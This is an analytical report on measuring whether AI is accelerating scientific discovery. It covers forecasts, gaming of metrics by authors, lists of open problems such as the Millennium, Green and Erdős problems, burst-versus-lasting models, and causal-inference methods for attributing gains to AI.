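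The Riemann proof may take a while even to be published. According to Landymore's *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge released it as computer code without a readable paper and says a written version would run to 60,000 pages. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) calls the hypothesis "the most classical and compelling" of its challenges. But the institute will award the prize only once mathematicians understand the proof and broadly accept it, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic but withholds $1 million* (2026).

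The forecast therefore combined two questions, when AI would find a proof and when Clay would recognise it. Mayland put the chance for 2027 at 2 percent almost entirely because of the two-year rule. A panellist who expected a proof in 2026 could reasonably have given a low figure for 2030. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) had stricter conditions, requiring an AI working independently and a proof in a peer-reviewed journal. The median forecast of its 17 forecasters in June 2026 was December 2035. Forecasters should answer separate questions about the discovery and its recognition, because only the discovery bears on the speed of science.

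One event can't show whether the panel was badly calibrated, since events with a 20 percent chance happen a fifth of the time. Longer records are mixed. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that median forecasts were close on most AI benchmarks but 20 percentage points too low on one cybersecurity benchmark. Mayland gave 40 percent for 2030, twice the panel's figure, mainly because Hassabis had suggested in early 2025 that a solution might be a year and a half away. OpenAI's proof came about 20 months later. Hassabis, an executive with a commercial interest, was a better guide here than the typical expert, though nobody could have known that beforehand.

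Forecasts of a later rating also need careful wording. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panellists what share of the panel would, in 2030, describe AI progress as slow, moderate or rapid, and then presented the answers as the probability of each scenario. A forecaster who is certain that 60 percent will choose "slow" and 40 percent "rapid" would give "rapid" an expected share of 40 percent, but zero probability of being the panel's most common answer. The institute corrected its report and its post, *Introducing LEAP*, after critics pointed out the error. A study of discoveries should ask for the probability that most judges will place a result above a named anchor.

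AI could make such forecasts easier to produce. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compares AI models with superforecasters on general forecasting questions. The comparison relies on a statistical extrapolation, because the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, and it doesn't cover predictions of scientific recognition.

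### What happens when people aim for the signal

Zhu and colleagues warn about Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop working once people make it a target. If universities used the group's models for hiring or funding, researchers could choose topics and write abstracts to score well instead of doing better work.

Text scores would probably become unreliable fastest, because an author can keep rewriting an abstract until a model scores it higher. Authors could raise a novelty score just by coining terms. James found that papers scoring high on a citation-based measure of disruption tend to have longer titles and more jargon in their abstracts. A model trained to predict that measure could learn to give higher scores for those features, which any author can add.

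Early citations are harder to fake, but AI makes it easier to write the papers that contain them. Twenty quick follow-up papers would turn an ignored result into a well-cited one within a year. In contests such as the nanoGPT speedrun, a contributor could submit one improvement as several records, which would raise the count without making training any faster. New panels are fairly hard to game at first, since nobody knows what the judges like, but authors will learn to write for any panel that keeps the same judges and publishes its grades.

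Committees that award early prizes are small and guard their reputations, so authors can do little to influence them directly. But sponsors can create new prizes, which would raise any count of early prizes. Forecasts become less informative over time because a company that wants publicity will work on the problems that forecasters and prize committees have named. A solution to one of those problems is therefore weaker evidence about the rest of mathematics than a solution to a problem nobody had singled out.

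Gaming weakens the correlation between papers' scores and their merit. It also raises the average score, which an analyst could mistake for acceleration. Suppose that a score is the sum of a paper's merit and random noise, and correlates with merit at 0.70. If gaming adds points that vary as much as merit does and are unrelated to it, the correlation falls to 0.57. Analysts can detect this drop by checking each year's early scores against the later ratings of the same papers. If the correlation is lower for papers from 2031 than for papers from 2026, the early scores have become less reliable. This check is only possible if someone keeps collecting the later ratings.

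### What to collect now

A panel that starts in the next few months could support fair comparisons in 2031 and 2036. In each round, judges would rate papers of three different ages. The table gives the papers' publication years.

| Age of the papers | Rated now | Rated in 2031 | Rated in 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | 2026 | 2031 | 2036 |
| Five years | 2021 | 2026 | 2031 |
| Ten years | 2016 | 2021 | 2026 |

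Each row compares papers of the same age, and the five-year row would give the first useful result, in 2031. Papers from 2026 appear in every round, so their ratings would show how well judgements of new work predict judgements made five or ten years later. For the top row, the only baseline from before AI tools spread is older records such as the Wellcome ratings of 2005. With 700 papers in each cell and two judges for each paper, a round would need 4,200 ratings.

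The organisers would also need to save the faster signals for the same papers:

- **Citations.** They should keep a dated copy of one citation database in every round. Three-year counts for the 2026 papers will be complete at the start of 2030, and those for the 2021 papers are already complete.
- **Model scores.** They should score the 2026 abstracts now with an openly available model, and keep a copy of that model and its instructions.
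- **Forecasts.** They should ask a separate group of scientists for the chance that most judges in 2031 and in 2036 will place each paper above a named anchor.
- **Contests.** Two people should grade each new record without knowing whether an AI helped, and contributors should log their failed attempts.
- **Prizes.** For each Nobel, they should record the earliest and latest dates of the work, any earlier Lasker or Breakthrough Prize, and what AI contributed.

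The organisers should keep the list of sampled papers, the scores and the forecasts secret until 2036. If authors or judges knew which papers were in the sample, they could promote them or treat them differently. To prove later that the files hadn't changed, the organisers could publish a digital fingerprint of them now, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered a single character.

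## Counting solved problems and broken records

A list of open problems defines in advance what counts as a discovery. Experts who rate a finished discovery already know what came of it, and citation scores depend on how later authors write. Hindsight and citation habits don't affect a count of solved problems. If a mathematician listed a problem in 2018, a solution in 2026 counts as much as one in 2019, however famous either becomes. Contest records have the same advantage, because the rules define a better result before anyone achieves it. Solutions and records also usually become public within days or months.

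Problem lists have limited coverage because they can contain only questions that somebody has thought to ask. In 19 of the 33 physics Nobels for new phenomena that Schindler examined, scientists had found something they did not expect, so no list could have included it. METR points out that a field generally has a single score only where answers are easy to check. The fast counts available in 2026 therefore come from software security, mathematics and algorithms, and none covers biology or chemistry.

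### What the public records showed in August

For METR's August note, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush tried to find every public series of discoveries. AI agents collected and analysed the data, and the researchers audited the results. They plotted each series and looked for a change in slope, taking January 2026 as the point when AI's effects might become visible. They counted every discovery, whether or not anyone credited an AI, so the totals include work by people who used AI without mentioning it.

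Software vulnerabilities, flaws that an attacker could exploit, rose the most. The table shows how many the makers of four products disclosed.

| Product | 2025 | 2026, up to the date shown | Yearly pace compared with 2025 | Credited to AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cURL (transfers data over networks) | 9 | 36 (24 June) | 8 times | 15 |
| OpenSSL (encrypts connections) | 6 | 39 (5 August) | 11 times | 18 |
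| Firefox | 210 | 342 (4 August) | 2.8 times | 37 |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 (11 August) | 2.5 times | 26 |

The US National Vulnerability Database, which covers all kinds of software, had added as many entries by early August as in all of 2025, about 1.7 times the 2025 pace.

In cURL, two of the nine flaws in 2025 were rated above low severity, compared with 14 of the 36 in under six months of 2026. Flaws credited to AI were milder than the rest, with 12 of 15 rated low. Across the other sources, METR found that the more severe categories generally grew more slowly. Growth was slower still among flaws that attackers had exploited, according to VulnCheck's figures. The rise in important vulnerabilities is therefore probably real but much smaller than the headline counts suggest.

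METR found no clear acceleration in seven records of progress in algorithms.

| Record | What improves | Recent progress |
|---|---|---|
| nanoGPT speedrun | Time to train a small language model | Regular records since September 2025, after eight slow months |
| CIFAR-10 speedrun | Time to train an image classifier on one chip | An AI system cut the record by about 23% |
| Hutter Prize | Size of a compressed gigabyte of Wikipedia | No new record since October 2023 |
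| Gurobi | Speed of software for planning and scheduling problems | Gains of 13%, 8.6%, 13.1% and 0.6% in 2022 to 2025 |
| MIPLIB | Best known answers to a library of such problems | Biggest waves of improvement in 2019 and 2020 |
| Stockfish | Strength of a chess program on fixed hardware | About 50 rating points a year since 2013 |
| Matrix multiplication | Proven limit on how fast the work grows with the size of the matrices | Exponent down from 2.3737 to 2.3713 since 2010 |

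AI contributed to the first two records, but the gains were not unusually large. METR calls the flat slopes a puzzle, because in January researchers had used a simple AI system to improve the best known result on all five optimisation problems they tried. Secrecy may be part of the explanation, since AI companies have little reason to enter their improvements in public contests. The slope can also stay steady despite some help from AI if each improvement is harder to find than the last.

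METR judges that AI is probably speeding up mathematics, though the effect is hard to measure. The number of combinatorics papers on arXiv has doubled, but paper counts don't measure discoveries, and they can also miss a great deal of work. In October, for example, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics papers on the code-sharing site GitHub in one day, nearly as many as arXiv received in combinatorics in July.

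Lists of famous problems are more meaningful but produce few events. David Hilbert's list of 1900 has 28 parts by METR's count, and the last dated solution came in 1998. Stephen Smale's list of 1998 has 18 problems, and five had been solved by August, including the Jacobian conjecture, which was settled by a counterexample. The Open Problems Project lists 78 questions in computational geometry, of which 17 had been solved, only four of them since 2010 and none in 2026. At that pace, about 0.2 solutions would be expected in seven months, so finding none is not evidence for or against an effect of AI.

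### Ben Green's 100 problems

Since 2018, the Oxford mathematician Ben Green has circulated a list of open problems in number theory and neighbouring fields. METR found 13 dated solutions from 2019 to 2025, or just under two a year, which is enough to support a calculation.

In the eight months or so between Green's last revision, in December 2025, and METR's note, three more followed:

- Liam Price, a hobbyist, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro settled Problem 44 in the negative.
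- OpenAI's model Astra constructed a non-sofic group, one that permutations of finite sets cannot approximate, which answers half of Problem 100.
- Ma, Tang and Xu resolved Problem 90, for which METR mentions no AI.

The old rate would have produced about 1.2 solutions in that time. At that rate, the Poisson probability of three or more solutions is about 12 percent, so the result is only weak evidence of acceleration. A stricter count would leave out the half-answered problem, giving two solutions, and the probability of two or more is about one third.

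Because so few problems are solved each year, confirming that the rate had doubled would take about five years, until the end of 2030. Green can add, reword or remove problems, which complicates the test, so an analyst should keep using the December 2025 version of his list.

### From August to November

The most famous results came after METR's note, which called the list of Millennium Prize Problems too sparse to use. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose the seven problems in 2000, and mathematicians had solved only the Poincaré conjecture in 25 years. OpenAI's proof about the Navier-Stokes equations followed on 8 September, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November.

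At the earlier rate of one solution in 25 years, the chance of two or more in a single year would be less than one in a thousand. A rate based on a single event is very uncertain, but even at five times that rate, the chance would be under 2 percent. Solutions to these problems have almost certainly become more frequent. But seven problems are far too few to represent mathematics, and companies had singled them out.

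OpenAI's October release, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, is a much larger sample. It announced results from an unreleased model that had used, on average, about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) analysed the release in *On mass-produced math*. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 open problems and published papers on 372 of them. OpenAI classed 63 percent of these as full solutions and another 27 percent as solutions of special cases, and 42 percent came with computer-checked proofs. Within four days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, so counts of solutions need to include withdrawals too.

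There were about 234 full solutions, or 6 percent of the problems attempted. Before 2026, mathematicians solved about 1.8 percent of Green's list each year. At that pace, they would have solved about 74 of OpenAI's 4,000 problems a year, so one release amounted to about three years' work. The comparison is rough because OpenAI's problems may have been easier than Green's, but they would have to be much easier to explain the gap.

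One result in the release shows that a list of solved problems can miss partial progress. The Riemann hypothesis concerns the points where the zeta function equals zero. The positions of these zeros determine how far the number of primes below *x* can stray from the predicted value. The error can't grow much faster than some power of *x*, and the hypothesis puts the exponent at 1/2. For more than a century, nobody could prove any exponent below 1. OpenAI's model proved 7/8 in October, and Alpöge and Claude proved 1/2 in November.

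A list of solved problems shows no solutions in October and one in November. A record of the best proven power shows two large drops within seven weeks, after which the power can't fall any further. METR collected other series of mathematical bounds but did not understand them well enough to draw conclusions about their speed.

### Grading problems before anyone solves them

Lists of open problems usually mix trivial questions with profound ones. The research organisation Epoch AI deals with this in its collection FrontierMath: Open Problems by having mathematicians judge how notable a solution would be before one exists. An editorial board of Thomas Bloom, Daniel Litt and Dan Romik reviewed problems that other mathematicians had proposed. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* defines four tiers.

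| Tier | What earns it |
|---|---|
| Moderately interesting | At least ten years old, with attempts by at least two independent teams |
| Solid result | A strong researcher would be happy if their typical work reached this level |
| Major advance | A typical mathematician in the broad area, such as number theory, would take note and probably learn the outline of the solution |
| Breakthrough | A typical mathematician in any area would want to know, and the result could be among the year's best |

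When several tiers seemed plausible, the board chose the lower one. The tiers let an analyst count major advances separately from minor ones without asking judges afterwards. In August, The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* reported that AI had not solved any problem in the top two tiers.

Hindsight can still affect the count if the organisers edit the list. In March, Epoch removed a problem whose page already described an AI-generated solution, after deciding that a solution would not be worth publishing. In July it removed another that, in hindsight, did not meet the minimum standard. Both decisions may have been right, but removing problems because they turned out to be minor brings back the judgement that a fixed list is meant to avoid. An analyst should keep a copy of the original list and report results with and without the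 removed problems.

FrontierMath Erdős, which Epoch launched in September, uses a single high standard instead of tiers. Bloom's website catalogues 1,217 problems posed by Paul Erdős, of which 652 were open in September. Bloom picked 68 that were open in August and that he considered both difficult and interesting. He also required that a solution by a person would merit a paper in a high-level journal. A model gets one attempt at each problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours and no internet access, and has to write a proof or disproof in Lean.

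| Who tried | Solved, out of 68 |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1, each on the standard budget | 0 |
| GPT-6 Astra, on the standard budget | 2 |
| GPT-6 Astra, including further attempts | 5 |
| Anyone, by 29 October | 17 |

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the first three results. Its *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the last, which includes solutions from OpenAI's October release. Additional attempts by GPT-6 Astra raised the cost from about $20,000 to more than $220,000, so scores are comparable only when budgets are similar.

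The total of 17 solutions in under three months is at least ten times a rough baseline. From the start of 2024 to August 2025, Bloom changed the status of 111 problems from open to solved, or about 5.5 a month. With about 700 open problems, that is 0.8 percent a month, so 68 typical problems would yield about 1.6 solutions in three months. Bloom chose harder problems than usual, so the true baseline is probably lower. Many of the 17 solutions came from a single release, so they are not independent events, but the difference is too big to be luck.

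Bloom's list can also be used to test predictions. METR quotes the mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki, who expected in August that AI would solve about 99 percent of current questions by the end of 2026, which would mean 67 of the 68 on the list.

It is harder to decide who solved a problem than whether it has been solved. Until September, Epoch AI credited AI only for problems it had solved entirely on its own, and credited humans for the rest. In August, Epoch credited humans for solving a problem about the finite group M23, which asks whether the group can describe the symmetries among the solutions of a polynomial equation with rational coefficients. The team had used AI, and one member said it would be practically impossible to draw a sharp line between the human and AI contributions. A day later, Epoch provisionally credited AI for a Hadamard matrix of order 668 (a grid of plus and minus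 ones in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places), although three people and Claude had found it.

On 16 September Epoch introduced the label "human + AI" for solutions in which AI was instrumental but did not work alone, and relabelled several earlier ones. It suggests treating these as AI solutions in analyses with only two categories. A chart of AI's share that followed this advice could jump in September because of the new rule. The total number of solutions doesn't depend on the labels, so it is the safer measure of acceleration.

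### Solutions that nobody had noticed

A list of solved problems can show when someone noticed a solution rather than when someone found it. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* reports that some of Bloom's 111 status changes were for proofs that were already years old. On Christmas Day 2025, the Cambridge undergraduate Kevin Barreto announced that he and Price had solved Problem 333 with AI. Within hours, another user pointed out that Erdős had published a solution in 1977.

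AI makes this error more common because it is good at searching old papers. In January a team led by Google DeepMind examined 700 problems that Bloom had marked as open. It solved four and found forgotten solutions to nine more. Counting every problem whose status changed from open to solved would have given 13 new solutions instead of four.

METR avoids the error by dating each solution from the year of the paper that Bloom cites. Bloom warns against using his references this way, so METR treats the series as very weak evidence until someone dates the solutions more carefully. The method also undercounts the latest year, because nobody has yet noticed some of the solutions published that year. The series rises in 2024 for reasons the researchers can't explain, and the same cause may have contributed to the further rise in 2026.

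### Problems a computer can check

Epoch's Open Problems collection accepts a problem only if a computer program can verify the answer. This makes it easy to test many AI systems, but it favours questions that ask for a concrete object, such as a matrix or a counterexample. In Epoch AI's *Editorial Board Commentary*, Romik notes that the collection could include a result like a disproof of the Riemann hypothesis, but not a proof of it. The most famous mathematical result of 2026 therefore couldn't have been included. Epoch acknowledges that AI may be especially well suited to the kinds of problems the collection can include.

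Some of the problems may have no solution that a computer could check. Epoch estimates that the share is very likely above 10 percent and probably below 40 percent. The July version has 50 problems, so progress might stop after 30 to 45 solutions regardless of AI's ability.

Requiring a Lean proof allows a wider range of questions, but it also tests whether a model can translate its argument into code. OpenAI's disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language. The Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mostly because the proof relied on a deep theorem that nobody had yet translated into Lean. A model could have a correct idea but run out of money before finishing the code. If models got better only at writing Lean, the number of solved problems would rise without any improvement in their mathematical ideas.

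Checking can also produce a success rate. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Chaudhuri et al., 2026) reports that Google DeepMind researchers gave their agents 353 open Erdős problems already written in formal language, and the best agent solved nine. That agent also proved 44 of 492 conjectures from an online encyclopedia of number sequences. Because the researchers reported every problem they tried, someone could repeat the test with a newer model and compare the rates, which isn't possible when an announcement mentions only successes.

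### Famous lists attract effort

Companies and hobbyists concentrate on well-known problems, so the rate of solutions can rise faster on a famous list than in the rest of mathematics. For example, OpenAI set its model to work on all six remaining Millennium problems on 1 September, after rumours that someone had solved two of them. According to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026), the company ran as many as 10,000 copies of its AI at once for about 88 hours and spent millions of dollars.

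Bloom's website had a similar effect. He set it up in 2023 for his own use, and the comments he enabled in August 2025 turned it into a meeting place for hobbyists and professionals. AI companies then realised they could use it as a benchmark. Some of the people who used to solve these problems have stopped. Noga Alon, a Princeton mathematician who has solved a few dozen, told Quanta that he no longer tries because AI now solves them.

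Alon's departure makes it hard to know what would have happened without AI. If people abandon a list, AI's share of its solutions rises even when AI solves no more than before, and the total number solved could fall. An analyst can reduce this distortion by also tracking an obscure list of problems, matched to the famous one by field and difficulty. If problems are solved faster only on the famous list, attention is the likely reason. The obscure list has to stay out of the news, which gets harder when a company can attempt 4,000 problems at a time.

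### Solutions without understanding

On 11 September, three days after OpenAI's Navier-Stokes announcement, 25 Fields Medal winners objected to using problems as a benchmark. Tao (2026) published their declaration in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. The mathematicians accept that AI can solve major problems, but argue that a solution is only a tool for reaching conceptual understanding and a proxy for it. Mathematicians value a famous problem partly because solving it has usually required a new idea, which others then explain, simplify and teach. Quickly producing true-or-false verdicts could damage the process that yields new ideas, and hurried announcements leave too little time to explain the methods or credit earlier work.

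The declaration had more than 7,000 signatures within a week. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replied in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) that standards of understanding and proof have always changed. He cited the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof runs to thousands of pages and can't be fully absorbed by any one person.

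Nguyen has a point about proof, but his example doesn't help us compare years. Before 2026 a solution nearly always came with an explanation that some mathematicians understood, so a count of solutions was also a rough count of new ideas. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came without such an explanation. Alpöge released only code, and his attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*. Counting this proof as equal to Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture overstates how fast understanding is growing.

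Mathematicians have built on some AI solutions, as they traditionally do with human ones. The unit distance disproof used methods from algebraic number theory that nobody had successfully applied to the problem before. Mathematicians improved on it within weeks, and four of them, including Bloom, used related techniques to disprove a version of another Erdős conjecture. Bloom suggests asking whether a solution's methods are new, whether they solve other problems and whether they change how mathematicians see an area. Analysts could record the answers one year and five years after each solution. This would bring back some of the delay that lists avoid, but only in judging how much a solution matters.

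### Bursts and lasting acceleration

AI systems tend to solve the easiest problems first. Tao has said that AI was very good at exploring the long tail of Erdős problems and "knocking off the easiest". By his count, AI had helped to solve about 50, with some 600 still open. If a new model solves every problem within its reach in a few weeks, the rate of solutions will surge and then fall, and anyone who measures it during the surge will greatly overestimate the lasting change.

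Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, describe this pattern mathematically. Discoveries are apples on a tree. People can reach all of them, while an AI agent works faster but can reach only the lower ones. The share of apples still on the tree is

remaining = λ × e^(−r_H x_H − r_A x_A) + (1 − λ) × e^(−r_H x_H)

Here λ is the share of apples within the agent's reach. People put in effort x_H, and r_H measures how quickly they find apples with that effort. x_A and r_A are the same quantities for the agent. The two parts of the formula cover the low apples, which both people and the agent pick, and the high ones, which only people pick.

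Suppose a list has 100 problems and people solve about 2 percent of the remaining ones each year. An AI model arrives that can solve 20 of the problems, and after a year only about three of those 20 remain unsolved. The table compares this case with three others. In one, a better model arrives every two years and can solve 20 more problems. In another, AI solves no problems itself but doubles the rate at which people solve them.

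| Year | Solved without AI | One AI model | A better model every two years | People twice as fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 18.9 | 18.9 | 3.9 |
| 2 | 1.9 | 3.9 | 3.9 | 3.8 |
| 3 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 18.1 | 3.6 |
| 4 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| 5 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 17.0 | 3.3 |

With one AI model, an analyst who looked after the first year would report a ninefold rise in the rate of solved problems. By the third year the rate is lower than it would have been without AI, because the model has already solved easy problems that people would have solved later. The five-year total is nearly three times what people alone would have produced, which looks like a lasting tripling unless the analyst plots each year separately.

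A better model every two years produces repeated bursts, which in practice would run together. Cunningham and Shetty expect overall progress to look smooth because companies release models so often and human discoveries open up new work for agents. The rate would stay high as long as new models could solve problems that earlier ones couldn't. On a fixed list, the high rate has to end when the problems run out, even if AI continues to improve.

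The results on Bloom's 68 problems fit the model fairly well. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems on the standard budget and five with about ten times as much spending. Epoch ran 172 attempts on the problems Astra didn't solve, usually two to five on each, and all failed. Five weeks after the launch, OpenAI released results from a more capable model, which solved many of the others. Bloom had predicted that solutions to Epoch's other collection would come in batches after each new model, followed by long quiet periods. Litt expected a run of easier solutions and then a lull.

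The model could also explain part of METR's puzzle about algorithms. If an agent makes a single 15 percent improvement and then stalls, Gurobi would have one slightly better year than usual, and its long-run rate of improvement would hardly change. Agents can therefore improve the best known result on every problem they try without changing the long-run rate.

The model assumes that the apples are there from the start, but in mathematics a solution such as the unit distance disproof can bring other problems within reach. The model also leaves out the help AI gives people, which would produce the steadier rise in the table's last column. Real progress probably combines both effects, so a burst on one list doesn't rule out a lasting gain.

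To tell a lasting gain in people's own productivity from a burst of results after each model release, an analyst can record when each major model came out and compare the number of results in the quiet months between releases with the number in the same calendar months before AI. A lasting gain should raise the count in the quiet months too. Mathematicians could also draw up a new list of problems every year by the same criteria and record what share of it anyone solves within 12 months. Each list would probably be harder than the last, because it would contain only problems that the previous year's models had failed to solve, so even a constant share would suggest that problem-solving was improving.

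## Working out whether AI caused a change

Suppose the number of major discoveries has clearly risen above its baseline. To show that AI caused the rise, an analyst has to estimate how many of those discoveries scientists would have made without it. Nobody can observe that number, so analysts use a stand-in, such as the discoveries that nobody credits to AI, the output of scientists who don't use it, or the record of a field it has barely affected.

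### Discoveries credited to AI

The simplest method is to count the discoveries credited to AI, but scientists have reasons to hide AI's help and AI companies have reasons to advertise it. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (Castellacci, Ciarli and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 1.5 percent of medical manuscripts disclose help from a language model, although every major publisher has issued disclosure rules since 2023. It also reports that people rate a manuscript 0.32 points lower on a five-point scale when they learn that AI helped with it. If journals enforced their rules and disclosure rose to 15 percent, the number of papers credited to AI would rise tenfold without any change in how scientists work.

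AI companies have an incentive to overstate their models' role in a discovery, because solving a problem is good publicity. Their announcements can also leave out failed attempts and how much people contributed. Broad definitions of AI-related research inflate the count too. Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026) counts about 80,150 AI-related papers in the natural sciences in 2025, up 26 percent in a year, but notes that the list of AI discoveries confirmed by experiment remained short.

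Even when a discovery is correctly credited to AI, that doesn't prove that AI raised the rate of discovery, since a person might have made the same discovery a few months later. One check is to compare the number of discoveries credited to AI with the number above the baseline. At its 2025 pace, the cURL software project would have disclosed about four flaws by 24 June 2026. It disclosed 36, which is 32 more than expected, and credited 15 of them to AI, less than half of the excess. Undisclosed AI use might explain the rest, but so might more people searching. If the number credited to AI had been larger than the excess, some of those flaws would probably have been found without AI.

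### Scientists who use AI and scientists who don't

In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained a language model to tell from a paper's title and abstract whether the research used AI. They applied it to 41.3 million natural-science papers from 1980 to 2025 and found 310,957 that used AI, or 0.75 percent. Many of these used older machine-learning methods, so the results are weak evidence about today's systems. Scientists who had published at least one AI paper published 3.02 times more papers a year and received 4.84 times more citations than those who had not.

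Productive scientists may adopt new tools first. *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) cites a study which found that highly productive structural biologists were more likely to adopt AlphaFold. Hao and colleagues' definition of an AI user adds to the problem, because a scientist who writes more papers has more chances to write one that uses AI.

An invented example shows how large this bias can be. Suppose that 900 scientists write two papers each and 100 write 20 each, and that every paper has a 1 percent chance of involving AI. About 18 scientists in each group will use AI at least once and count as AI users. These 36 users average 11 papers and everyone else averages 3.5, so the users seem about three times as productive even though AI did not raise their output.

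Hao and colleagues also compared scientists with similar early careers and still found a gap. They concluded that AI contributes to it, but acknowledge that they can't fully establish cause. Matching on early careers doesn't remove the bias, because each later paper is another chance for a scientist to be counted as an AI user.

Their other well-known figure is that AI "shrinks" the range of topics by 4.63 percent. They placed papers in a mathematical space where similar papers lie close together, and found that a sample of AI papers covered 4.63 percent less of the space than a sample of other papers. The figure is not a count of topics, and it doesn't show that science has narrowed over time. AI papers cluster in areas with plenty of data, where scientists may have clustered even without AI.

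In *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?*, Ding, Lawson and Shapira (2026) compared 697,551 papers that used AI with 430,165 that did not, all from 2004 to 2024. They ranked each paper by novelty and by citations, averaged the two ranks, and called the top tenth highly creative. They measured novelty in two ways, by unusual combinations of journals in the reference list and by new phrases that later papers reused. After they controlled for year, field, team size and other features, AI papers were 4.8 to 11.6 percentage points more likely to be highly creative, depending on the measure.

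Ding and colleagues did not control for who wrote the papers, so a strong group that adopted AI would raise the score for AI papers even if its work was just as good before. They also note that part of the AI papers' novelty, "perhaps even largely", may be mechanical. A biologist who applies a computer-vision program has to cite both biology and computer science, which counts as an unusual combination. Over three years, papers that applied existing AI tools gained 12.6 points on the measure based on combinations but only 3.3 on the one based on new phrases.

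Comparing scientists with their own earlier output controls for fixed differences between them. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, a team from Cornell and Berkeley dated each scientist's adoption of AI to the first paper whose abstract a detector flagged as AI-assisted. Adopters' output then rose relative to that of similar scientists who were never flagged, by 36 percent on arXiv, 53 percent on the biology server bioRxiv and 60 percent on SSRN, a server for the social sciences.

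Dating adoption by a scientist's first flagged paper biases this comparison. Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026), in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models*, point out that the month before adoption can't contain a flagged paper, and that months with few papers are the most likely to have none flagged. Suppose a scientist writes one paper a month on average and a detector flags 20 percent of papers at random. Months without a flagged paper will average 0.8 papers and later months will average one, so output will seem to rise by 25 percent.

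Renault and colleagues reran the study and got a rise of about 43 percent. They then replaced the detector with a rule that flagged any abstract containing "data", "paper" or "find", and got about 45 percent. Flagging papers at random still gave a rise of about 35 percent.

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2026) replied for the original team in *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity*. When they set the random flags to the same rate as their detector, adopters' output still rose by about 13 percent more than the random flags implied. They also identified adopters using only flags from 2023, and found that those scientists' output rose by 17 to 25 percent between early 2022 and early 2024, depending on how strict the detector was. The same procedure showed no rise in data from before ChatGPT. A more cautious choice of comparison group gave a rise of about 7 percent.

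The reply makes a persuasive case that adopters' output rose, though by less than the team first estimated. The team doesn't claim that AI caused the rise, since scientists may start using AI just as they become busier. More papers also don't necessarily mean more discoveries. *GenAI-Assisted Writing and Academic Performance* (2025), a study of social and behavioural scientists, found a much smaller effect on the standing of the journals they published in than on how many papers they published.

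An experiment avoids the selection problem by assigning AI at random. *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale* (2026) reports one in which researchers gave a random group of authors AI feedback on papers. Within a year, the group's use of language models was 5.29 percent higher than other authors'. That difference is too small to reveal an effect on discoveries. If authors normally used AI in 30 percent of their papers, the feedback would raise the share by 1.6 points. Even if AI increased the output of those extra users by a fifth, the group's average output would rise by only about 0.3 percent. A lottery for expensive AI access would be a much stronger test, provided that the losers couldn't easily buy the same tools.

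### Comparing fields before and after

If nobody can run an experiment, an analyst can compare a field that AI has affected strongly with one that it has affected little. This method, called difference-in-differences, takes the change in the exposed field and subtracts the change in the other:

effect = (exposed after − exposed before) − (other after − other before)

Suppose that expert panels count these major discoveries in two periods of equal length:

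| | Before AI | After AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed field | 100 | 150 | +50 |
| Less exposed field | 80 | 100 | +20 |
| Difference | | | +30 |

The less exposed field shows what would have happened without AI, so the estimate is that AI added 30 discoveries. The subtraction removes anything that raised both fields by the same amount, such as a general increase in funding. The result depends on the assumption that both fields would otherwise have changed equally, and several things can break it:

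- The exposed field may already have been growing faster. If it had gained 25 discoveries on the other field over an equally long earlier period, only five of the 30 would be left to explain.
- AI may have helped the less exposed field as well. If it produced ten of that field's 20 extra discoveries, the true effect on the exposed field is 40.
- Scientists may have changed fields. If they took ten discoveries a period with them into the exposed field, the estimate would rise by 20 although science as a whole had gained nothing.
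- Another cause may have affected only the exposed field, such as a new funding programme that began at about the same time.
- Adoption may have been gradual. If scientists in the exposed field were already using AI in the "before" period, the estimate would be too low.

The estimate also depends on whether growth is measured in counts or percentages. The less exposed field grew by 25 percent, and the same growth would have taken the exposed field to 125, which makes the effect 25 discoveries instead of 30. Chance is a bigger problem. If discoveries arrive independently, it would typically move the estimate of 30 by about 21, so that estimate is weak evidence of an effect. With ten times as many discoveries, the estimate would be 300 and the typical error only about 66.

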